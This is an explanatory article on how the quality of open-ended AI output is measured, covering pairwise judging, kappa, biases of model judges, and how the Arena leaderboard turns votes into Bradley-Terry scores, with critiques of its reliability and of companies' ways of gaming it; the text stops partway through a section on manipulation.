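# How the quality of open-ended AI output is measured, and how far anecdotes about model progress can be trusted

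## What does it mean to measure quality when there is no right answer?

Evaluating open-ended AI output means judging how good an AI system's work is when there is no list of correct answers. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write and converse from huge amounts of text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them for stories, essays, advice, business plans and designs. Companies use judgements of this work to train and advertise their models, researchers use them to track progress, and everyone else uses them, or their own impressions, to choose between products.

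When a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, anyone with an answer key can mark the result without using judgment. An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs and no answer key. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A marker can check that the output is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dull poem can pass all three checks. Readers want more from a poem, perhaps an original image or a rhythm that suits the subject. A longer checklist helps only so far, because somebody still has to decide whether the image is original.

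Open-ended requests are a large part of what people use chatbots for. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They counted 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 that allowed only one valid answer. Of the open-ended requests, 58% involved some kind of creative writing. These proportions are rough because another model classified the requests and the sample left out long requests and extended conversations.

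### Scores and comparisons

A judge can score a single output, say 7 out of 10, or pick the better of two outputs, which is called a pairwise comparison. Scoring demands more of the judge. To give a poem a 7, the judge has to compare it with an imagined poem that deserves a 7, and two judges are unlikely to imagine the same one. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) makes a similar point about scoring texts for bias, where the rater has to compare each text with a hypothetical baseline. It adds that pairwise comparisons are simpler than absolute scores and produce more agreement among judges.

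The drawback of comparisons is that they only rank texts. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) points out that comparison methods often cannot give an individual text an absolute score, which people need when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, a hospital that is considering letting a model draft letters to patients needs to know whether the letters are good enough to send. Learning that model A's letters are better than model B's doesn't answer this, because both sets may be unfit to send. The letters have to be judged against a standard in the judge's mind, and no number of comparisons can replace that judgement.

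Some tests combine comparative and absolute judgments. Visitors to Arena, the best-known public voting site (earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), see two anonymous responses and can vote for either one, call a tie, or declare both bad, which is an absolute judgment. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from 2025 and found that ties and "both bad" together made up 27.5%. Statisticians can turn the wins and losses into one strength score per model, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, but that score is still relative. If every model on the site improved by the same amount, the gaps between their scores would not change.

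### Blinding and order

A test is blind when the judge does not know which model or person produced the output. Human judges have favourite companies and have read the launch announcements, which can bias their judgments. Model judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the irrelevant features that earlier research had found to sway them, including length, formatting, the order of the candidates and planted information about the author.

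A model judge's choice between two responses can depend on the order in which it sees them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 model judges the same pairs of responses in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro departed by only 0.002, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, departed by 0.192, which means it favoured one position in about 69 verdicts out of 100. If a company tested its new model with a judge like that and always put the new model's output in the favoured position, the test would show a large improvement even if the new model were identical to the old one. Randomising the order spreads the bias evenly over both models, and showing each pair in both orders also reveals how strong the bias is.

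*RARE* (2026), a paper on training models for writing tasks, is a fair example of current practice. It tested which of two versions of its training method produced better video scripts. Two model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared 596 pairs of scripts blind and in both orders. Over 80% of their preferences held when the order changed, and the rest depended on placement, so they give no information about the scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs blind, with three ratings per pair. The majority favoured one version in 38 pairs and the other in 13, and nine pairs ended in ties or without a majority. Counting those nine as half a win each gives the better version a score of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. Sixty pairs were enough to pick a winner but left the size of its advantage quite uncertain.

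### Reliability and validity

Blinding and random order protect against particular errors. To judge a measure overall, social scientists use two older ideas, reliability and validity, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science with the questions "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" Reliability is how far repeated judgements, or different judges, agree. Validity is how far a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture.

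Both ideas come from fields where nobody can observe the thing of interest directly. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of researchers who use income to measure socioeconomic status, and so underrate an artist who has a fortune but earns little. They also describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of pupils' test results rated the teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. The quality of a story, like socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly. Votes and ratings are evidence of it, but inferring quality from them requires assumptions that need testing.

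A measure can be reliable or valid without being both. Trochim's *Reliability & Validity* compares measurements to shots at a target. A tight cluster far from the centre is reliable but not valid. Shots scattered all around the centre are unreliable, but their average is at the centre, so they give a valid estimate for the group and a poor one for any individual.

Model judges are often consistent but wrong. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always picks response A agrees with itself perfectly, though its verdicts have nothing to do with the responses. Two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeatability while showing a strong bias towards one position. Chen and colleagues built an experiment to detect this problem, in which seven model judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. Some edits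 to the claims changed only the wording, while others changed the substance, for instance by stretching a result about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided beforehand which edits should change a judge's verdict. With the judges set to a comparable level of consistency, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the ones that mattered. These judges would have passed a test of consistency alone. The exact figures may not carry over to judging whether a story is good, which is a broader question than whether a claim outruns its evidence.

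One casual reader's verdict on a poem may be worth very little, but the average of thousands may still be sound. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show when this works. Each reading from an ordinary ruler is slightly off, but the errors fall on both sides of the truth, so the average of many readings converges on the person's real height. On dating sites, men and women both overstate their height, men by more, so averaging more profiles gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. Similarly, if most voters share a liking for long, confident replies, averaging a million votes will remove the random error but not the effect of that preference.

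Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree, and that poor reliability makes it hard to assess. If a measure gives a different result each time, its results are hard to compare with anything else.

### Kappa

The obvious way to report reliability is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree. The trouble is that two people who toss coins instead of reading will agree on half of all pairwise comparisons. Kappa is a measure of agreement that takes out the part that chance would produce:

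kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean the judges agree less often than they would by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, gives the simplest case, in which each judge is equally likely to make either of two choices and chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Two judges who agree 54% of the time then have a kappa of (0.54 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.08. For a kappa of 0.41, they have to agree about 70% of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports both kappas for judgements of writing quality, 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among readers with graduate training in creative writing.

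Chance agreement is not always one half, so raw percentages can mislead. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians sorted 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal and agreed on 17 of them, or 85%. One doctor had called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement was 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa was a respectable 0.69. If each doctor had instead called 90% of the recordings normal, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17. The same problem arises when judges are asked whether an AI system's answers are acceptable and nearly all of the answers are.

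Norman and colleagues found the gap between percentage agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, in every model judge they tested. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human-judged comparisons, a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. If chance agreement were 50%, as with two equally likely options, kappa would be 0.70. Ties probably explain the difference, since the percentage left out every pair that the human had called a tie, while kappa apparently included them.

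Kappa is a measure of reliability and nothing more. Two judges who share a prejudice will score well on it.

### Error or taste

A low kappa can mean that the judges were careless, but careful readers also disagree. One may like a story's plain prose while another does not, and neither has made a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the opposing views cannot all be right. It lists several causes, including ambiguous material, unsure judges, differences of opinion, and cases where several answers are right.

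One way to tell error from taste is to ask the same person the same question again later. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) did this with four language tasks and found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time. At least that much of the disagreement cannot be settled taste. By contrast, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which presents a statistical framework for human labelling, found in its case study that disagreement mostly reflected stable differences between annotators, some of whom were consistently stricter than others. The balance between error and taste presumably varies with the task, and few studies collect the repeat judgements needed to measure it.

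The distinction matters because evaluators usually handle disagreement by averaging scores, which reduces error but hides differences in taste. Suppose ten readers rate two stories from 1 to 5. Everyone gives the bland story a 3, while half the readers give the strange one a 5 and the rest give it a 1. Both stories average 3, though no reader thinks they are equally good. Jiang and colleagues found a milder version of this when they had 25 people judge every item, collecting 18,750 scores of single responses and 12,500 pairwise verdicts. People often preferred different responses to the same request even though the average ratings were close. Most preference datasets have only a handful of judges per item, which is too few to distinguish a response that everyone finds adequate from one that divides its readers.

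### Where the judgements come from

Judgements of open-ended work come from four sources. Arenas are public sites where visitors compare two anonymous outputs and their votes produce a ranking. They collect more opinions than any laboratory could pay for, but the voters are whoever happens to visit. Expert panels use fewer, better-qualified judges. For Hemingway-bench, its ranking of models by writing quality, Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals make over 5,000 blind comparisons and also score the responses. The company criticises both quick public votes and automated grading, and it has a commercial interest in doing so. Model judges are language models that score or compare outputs in place of people. They cost little and can make many judgements quickly. The 21 judges in the work of Norman and colleagues produced about 541,000 judgements within five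 weeks. The fourth source is informal impressions, which people form by using a model and then share with colleagues or post online.

Informal impressions are the least controlled of these measures and probably the most influential in everyday choices. Users can post opinions of a new model within an hour of its release, while a panel of writers needs time to read. One absurd reply in a screenshot is also easier to remember than a table of win rates. And informal impressions concern the task the user cares about. A solicitor who wants help with letters to clients will learn more from three such letters than from a ranking based largely on programming questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of 51 mostly technical survey respondents had tried out models in this way, a practice it calls vibe-testing.

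The solicitor's test seems reasonably valid, since it directly assesses the letters in question. Its reliability is unknown. One person judged three letters, knowing which model wrote them, and might have formed the opposite impression from three other letters on another day.

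## How do arenas turn votes into a ranking?

An arena pools votes from many visitors and hides the models' names, which addresses both weaknesses of the solicitor's test, its few judgements and known authorship. Arena had collected over nine million votes on text alone by November 2026. It estimates its leaderboard statistically from those votes, and has changed its method several times since 2023.

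### One vote

A visitor to Arena's Battle Mode types a request and gets responses from two unnamed models, A and B, side by side. The visitor can ask the same pair follow-up questions before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that "both are bad" votes grew more common even for models that had not changed.

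Arena leaves some votes out of the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but only votes on anonymous models count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes other filters. When many people submit the same prompt, the site keeps only a limited number of those votes, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to identify a model, for instance by asking its name. These make up less than 4%. Since September 2025 the site has removed voters whose pattern of choices is statistically abnormal, such as people who seem to be clicking at random.

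Arena also decides which models compete in each battle. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and allows new or leading models to appear more often than the rest. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Companies can test unreleased models under code names, which some researchers think gives certain companies an unfair advantage.

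### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank the models would be by the percentage of battles each one won. But a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look better than it was. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by estimating every competitor's strength at the same time, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, a study of how people could manipulate such rankings, give the formula:

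P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. If they are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. The chance depends only on the difference a − b, which equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning.

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 votes. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so A's strength is 0.85 above B's. Arena stretches these small numbers onto the Elo scale, which chess players know from their own ratings, by multiplying them by about 174. A is then 147 points ahead. On this scale the formula becomes:

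P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win against it 64% of the time, and one that leads by 200 points should win 76%. A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice in use.

With hundreds of models, a computer has to find all the strengths together. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possibilities. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, describes the procedure in *Does style matter?* (2024). Each vote becomes a row of numbers with one column per model. The model on the left gets a 1, the model on the right gets a −1 and all the others get a 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

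Ties need a special rule. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. The formula has no separate outcome for "both responses are bad," so however a site records such a vote, the scores don't show that neither response was good enough.

The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A is 147 points above B, B is 70 points above C, and A should beat C about 78% of the time. This works only to the extent that a single number can describe each model. If C is unusually good at poems and A is weak at them, C might win most contests between the two when visitors ask for poems. The overall score averages performance on poems, code and recipes in whatever proportions visitors request them.

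### Why Arena dropped Elo updating

People still call Arena's scores Elo ratings, though the site borrows only the scale. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, did use the real Elo system when they launched the site in May 2023. It changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Models A and B both start at 1,000, with K at 32. A wins the first vote and rises to 1,016, while B falls to 984. B wins the second vote. Because A had the higher rating, it loses slightly more than it had gained and ends at 998.5, against 1,001.5 for B. If the votes had come in the opposite order, A would have finished ahead.

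Giving recent games more influence makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights does neither, so the order of the votes should not affect the ratings. But *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration from the site in which replaying the same votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

LMSYS first tried shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. This steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. In December 2023 it announced its move to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed, so the main gain was a better estimate of uncertainty.

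The new method assumes that each entry in the ranking is a single, unchanging model. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling votes for different versions of the same product. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which had shared one entry, scored 1,201 and 1,152 when rated separately. LMSYS used fixed versions where it could, but warned that companies can change the models they host without notice.

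### How certain is a rank?

If A wins 70 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from roughly 61% to 79%, which corresponds to a lead of about 78 to 230 points. The voters clearly prefer A, but a hundred votes are too few to show whether its advantage is moderate or large.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. In Arena's creative-writing ranking of 3 March 2026, a model with 1,144 votes had a margin of 18 points either way, one with 5,602 had a margin of 9, and one with 13,181 had a margin of 6. By the same arithmetic, separating two models that are 4 points apart takes around 29,000 head-to-head votes, while a 100-point gap takes fewer than 50.

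The site gives a rank spread beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst places the model could plausibly hold. The best place is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst place is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's. The leader in March, an Anthropic model, had a score of 1,487 with a margin of 18, so its interval began at 1,469. Seven other models had intervals reaching above that, so the leader's rank spread was 1 to 8. An OpenAI model in ninth place, with only 694 votes, had a spread of 1 to 29. The rule is cautious, since two intervals can overlap a little even when a direct test would show a difference between the models.

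Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the votes and recalculating the scores for each. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. At the same time, it improved the vote weighting that keeps models shown more often from dominating the estimate. The new weighting widened the intervals and created more ties in the ranking.

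These intervals cover only random variation in which visitors took part and which pairs they saw. They don't account for any bias that most visitors share.

### Style control

By 2024 the site's own researchers suspected that presentation was affecting the ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS responded with style control, which adds features of the responses to the regression as if they were competitors. The regression estimates a strength for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists, as it does for each model. If a model wins partly because it writes more, the regression attributes part of its success to length.

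For each feature, the regression calculates a relative difference by dividing the difference between the two responses' values by their sum, then puts the result on a common scale. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) count as nearly equal in length, with a relative difference of 0.02. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but their relative difference is 0.33.

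Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In a contest between equally strong models, one unit of extra length on the common scale would raise the longer response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long responses tend to contain more lists.

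The correction moved some models a long way. These are overall ranks from August 2024, when tied models shared a place:

| Model | Original rank | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
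| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

xAI's Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o-mini fell five. Claude 3 Opus rose six, mostly because of the formatting correction. The overall rank of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did not change after the full correction, although LMSYS announced a substantial rise for it too. On a subset of harder prompts, Llama climbed from fourth to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

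Style control cannot establish why people preferred longer responses. A response that explains its reasoning is longer than a bare answer and may also be better. The regression detects only that longer responses tend to win, so it may attribute to length some of the preference that the explanation caused. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials, which could vary length deliberately.

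The method also can't correct for features that nobody has counted. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Flattery and unearned confidence are harder to count. The effects of style also vary between tasks. When Arena found in August 2025 that they were different for web searches, it went back to uncorrected scores for that ranking while it investigated.

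In creative writing, length and layout are part of the work, whereas one can at least imagine separating the content of an answer about tax law from its presentation. Correcting votes on stories for length and layout may therefore remove some of the quality that readers were voting on.

Arena has since used the same technique on two biases in the voting. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May those votes have counted. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a variable for each bias to the regression.

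### The rankings in late 2026

Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of request, each calculated only from votes on that kind of request. Its creative-writing ranking of 22 November 2026 drew on 1,508,322 votes and covered 425 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both had 1,518. The model in fifteenth place had 1,482, so the leader should beat it only about 56% of the time.

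The lead was also still changing. Claude Fable 5.2 had joined the text rankings on 19 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's announcements. On 20 November, Arena scored it 9 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Two days and about 6,000 creative-writing votes later, the lead was down to 4 points, an expected win rate of 50.6%, though the models had presumably not changed.

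The choice of category matters more than such small shifts. In the overall text ranking from the same day, based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 only eighth with 1,502. Newer models also don't always rank higher in creative writing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, ranked 71st in that category, above the later GPT-5.2 in 145th place and GPT-5 in 163rd, both at their high reasoning settings.

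For images, visitors compare two pictures made from the same description. Fewer models compete, so each collects more votes. Arena's image ranking of 19 January 2026 had 4,269,684 votes for 42 models. The leader's margin was 4 points, but gaps between image models can be much larger than those at the top of the text rankings. *GPT Image 2*, an OpenAI model, led by more than 240 points in April 2026, according to *A New Top Banana* (2026), which means winning about four contests in five.

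Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a rival image arena. In autumn 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 led the company's *Text to Image Leaderboard*, Sunburst with 1,195 points from 13,645 samples and Flare with 1,189 from 13,000. Each score had a margin of error of 9 points, so either version could have been first. Scores from the two sites are not comparable, because each site has its own competitors and its own zero point.

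There is also an arena for web pages, where visitors describe a site they want, two anonymous models build it, and the visitors vote on the results. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a model needs the skills to make a site that looks appealing and works as intended, so a single vote reflects both the voter's taste and how well the site works. Since February 2026 Arena has ranked single-page sites separately from multi-file applications, and on 24 November it added a ranking for three-dimensional games, worlds and simulations. Design Arena, an independent site, applies the same kind of voting to design.

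Votes are less practical when a model works through a long task on its own, because few visitors will check every step of two attempts. Arena therefore ranks such agents using what people do during real sessions, such as downloading the finished file, voicing disapproval or asking the model to try again. This ranking opened in June 2026.

### From university project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena, according to Contrary Research. It had about 130,000 votes by December 2023 and more than 3.5 million by September 2025. During that time it became a company, and Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* names its founders as Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, who had all worked on the research.

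Investors have put $250 million into Arena over two rounds of funding, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. They include the venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed. The public uses the site for free, and Arena earns money by selling businesses, developers and AI laboratories evaluations based on human feedback.

Arena sells evaluations to AI laboratories, which also value a high rank and use it in their advertising. When Microsoft released an image model in August 2026, it put the model's rank in the headline of *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). It also advertised a gain of 79 points over the previous version, enough to win about 61% of direct contests between the two.

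## How far can an arena ranking be trusted?

A high rank on Arena helps sell a model, so companies have a reason to seek one by any means the rules allow. For example, they can test several versions of a model privately before releasing it.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how companies used this freedom. They combined records of two million battles and 243 models, including battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In those collected battles they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 private versions in Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. A company could see the scores of all its versions, while the public saw only the scores of those it released. Eight of the thirteen authors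 worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains random error because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is realistic for a model with about 1,000 votes. About two-thirds of scores would then fall within 10 points of the truth, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten would be more than 10 points too high. On average, the highest of the ten would be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, too high. With 27 versions, the expected excess is about 20 points.

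A 15-point difference is too small to notice in use, but it can change a model's rank, because only 7 points separated the top four models for creative writing in November 2026.

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, then called LMArena, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that publishes only its higher score can still rank higher because of that noise.

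The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing versions of varying strength. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points from just 10 versions in a summary in the same paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that these numbers resulted from how much variation the researchers had chosen to put into the simulation. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The error margins on Arena's published scores imply a similar gain of about 13 points. The excess also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 15 points too high after 1,000 lucky votes, 1,000 new votes should roughly halve the error.

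Much of the larger figure comes from picking a version that really does better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, counts this as a benefit, because helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. But "best" here means most liked by Arena's visitors. New votes correct for luck, but not for choosing a version that suits those visitors, because the new voters have much the same tastes. A company can also tune a version to suit those tastes, as Meta did with a Llama 4 entry, according to an Arena statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

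It is also unclear how open private testing was. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from universities and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts may be true, since a policy open to everyone can still be used mainly by companies in regular contact with the site.

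Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every version tested and cap the number that a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Arena adopted neither proposal. As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several versions privately and withdraw them. But the site now labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. A company that gives Arena's visitors early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it to avoid a bad score.

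### Unequal exposure

Arena shows leading models more often than others, which it says makes the site more enjoyable for visitors. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those from Reka, a small company, appeared in at most 3.3%.

This affects the scores less than one might expect, because Arena weights the votes to correct for it. The stronger complaint is that a company running its own model receives every request visitors send to that model, and can study those requests or train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%.

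The researchers also estimated how much of the data went to open models, whose weights anyone can download. LMArena complained that they had put this share at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. In the May 2025 version of the paper, those models received 8.9% of the data and other open-weight models received 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure.

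In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data made a small Cohere model much better at Arena's kind of request but no more knowledgeable. They trained three copies of the model that differed only in the share of training material taken from Arena (none, 30% or 70%). An AI model then judged each copy's responses against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests that Arena had published as a test set. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

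LMArena objected that the experiment could not show a gain on the live site because no humans voted in it. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about the size of the gain. The experiment also used a small model and a single training recipe, and a company with plenty of similar data from its own customers would presumably benefit less.

Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be dropped, at 88% to 89% compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This criticism led to a change. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025.

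Retiring models can distort a ranking because the mix of visitors' requests changes over time. Russian requests, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired in 2023 has a score based on the old mix, even if it was unusually good at Russian. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order, including the positions of some models that stayed. Real distortions are probably smaller, because the simulated models compared very differently on the two kinds of task, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second.

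### How many votes decide first place?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to delete to put a different model first. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first.

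In the two deleted votes, OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview, which was in second place, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a model ranked so high will almost always beat opponents ranked so low, so losing to them lowers its score far more than losing to a close rival would. Removing the two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a slightly later version of the same model.

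The researchers ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Judges | Votes or games deleted | Total | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | Visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
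| Search Arena (web searches) | Visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was sturdier because experts judged it and its 80 questions were carefully designed. Expert judging cannot be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly sturdy with a model as judge. MT-Bench also compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, came from different companies, while the top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of one product.

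Deleting 17 of more than 100,000 basketball games would change the top team, yet few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless. When two competitors are almost level, whether teams or models, a tiny change in the records can reverse their order. Deleting the most damaging votes is also a worst case that would hardly ever happen by accident.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested both points on the same Arena votes and six other datasets. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order. Making a lower model overtake a higher one so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took, on average, about 13 times as many well-chosen changes as just making it overtake. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions to change the top Arena model, while Huang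 and colleagues had needed two. The counts differ because neither method is certain to find the smallest possible set.

The two deleted votes therefore matter little to a reader who already treats overlapping intervals as a tie. But checking for overlap is not always enough. Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which one model was alone in first place even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost that position when they deleted a small share of the votes.

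### Manipulation

Someone who wants to raise a model's rank has easier options than deleting votes from Arena's records. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues tested several on about 100,000 published Arena votes covering 55 models. They expected the ranking to be vulnerable because it works much like the Borda count, an old election method with well-known weaknesses.

In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Arena's visitors never rank all the models, but if they compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry calculation orders the models by total wins. Each win, like a Borda point, means that one voter preferred the model to one rival.

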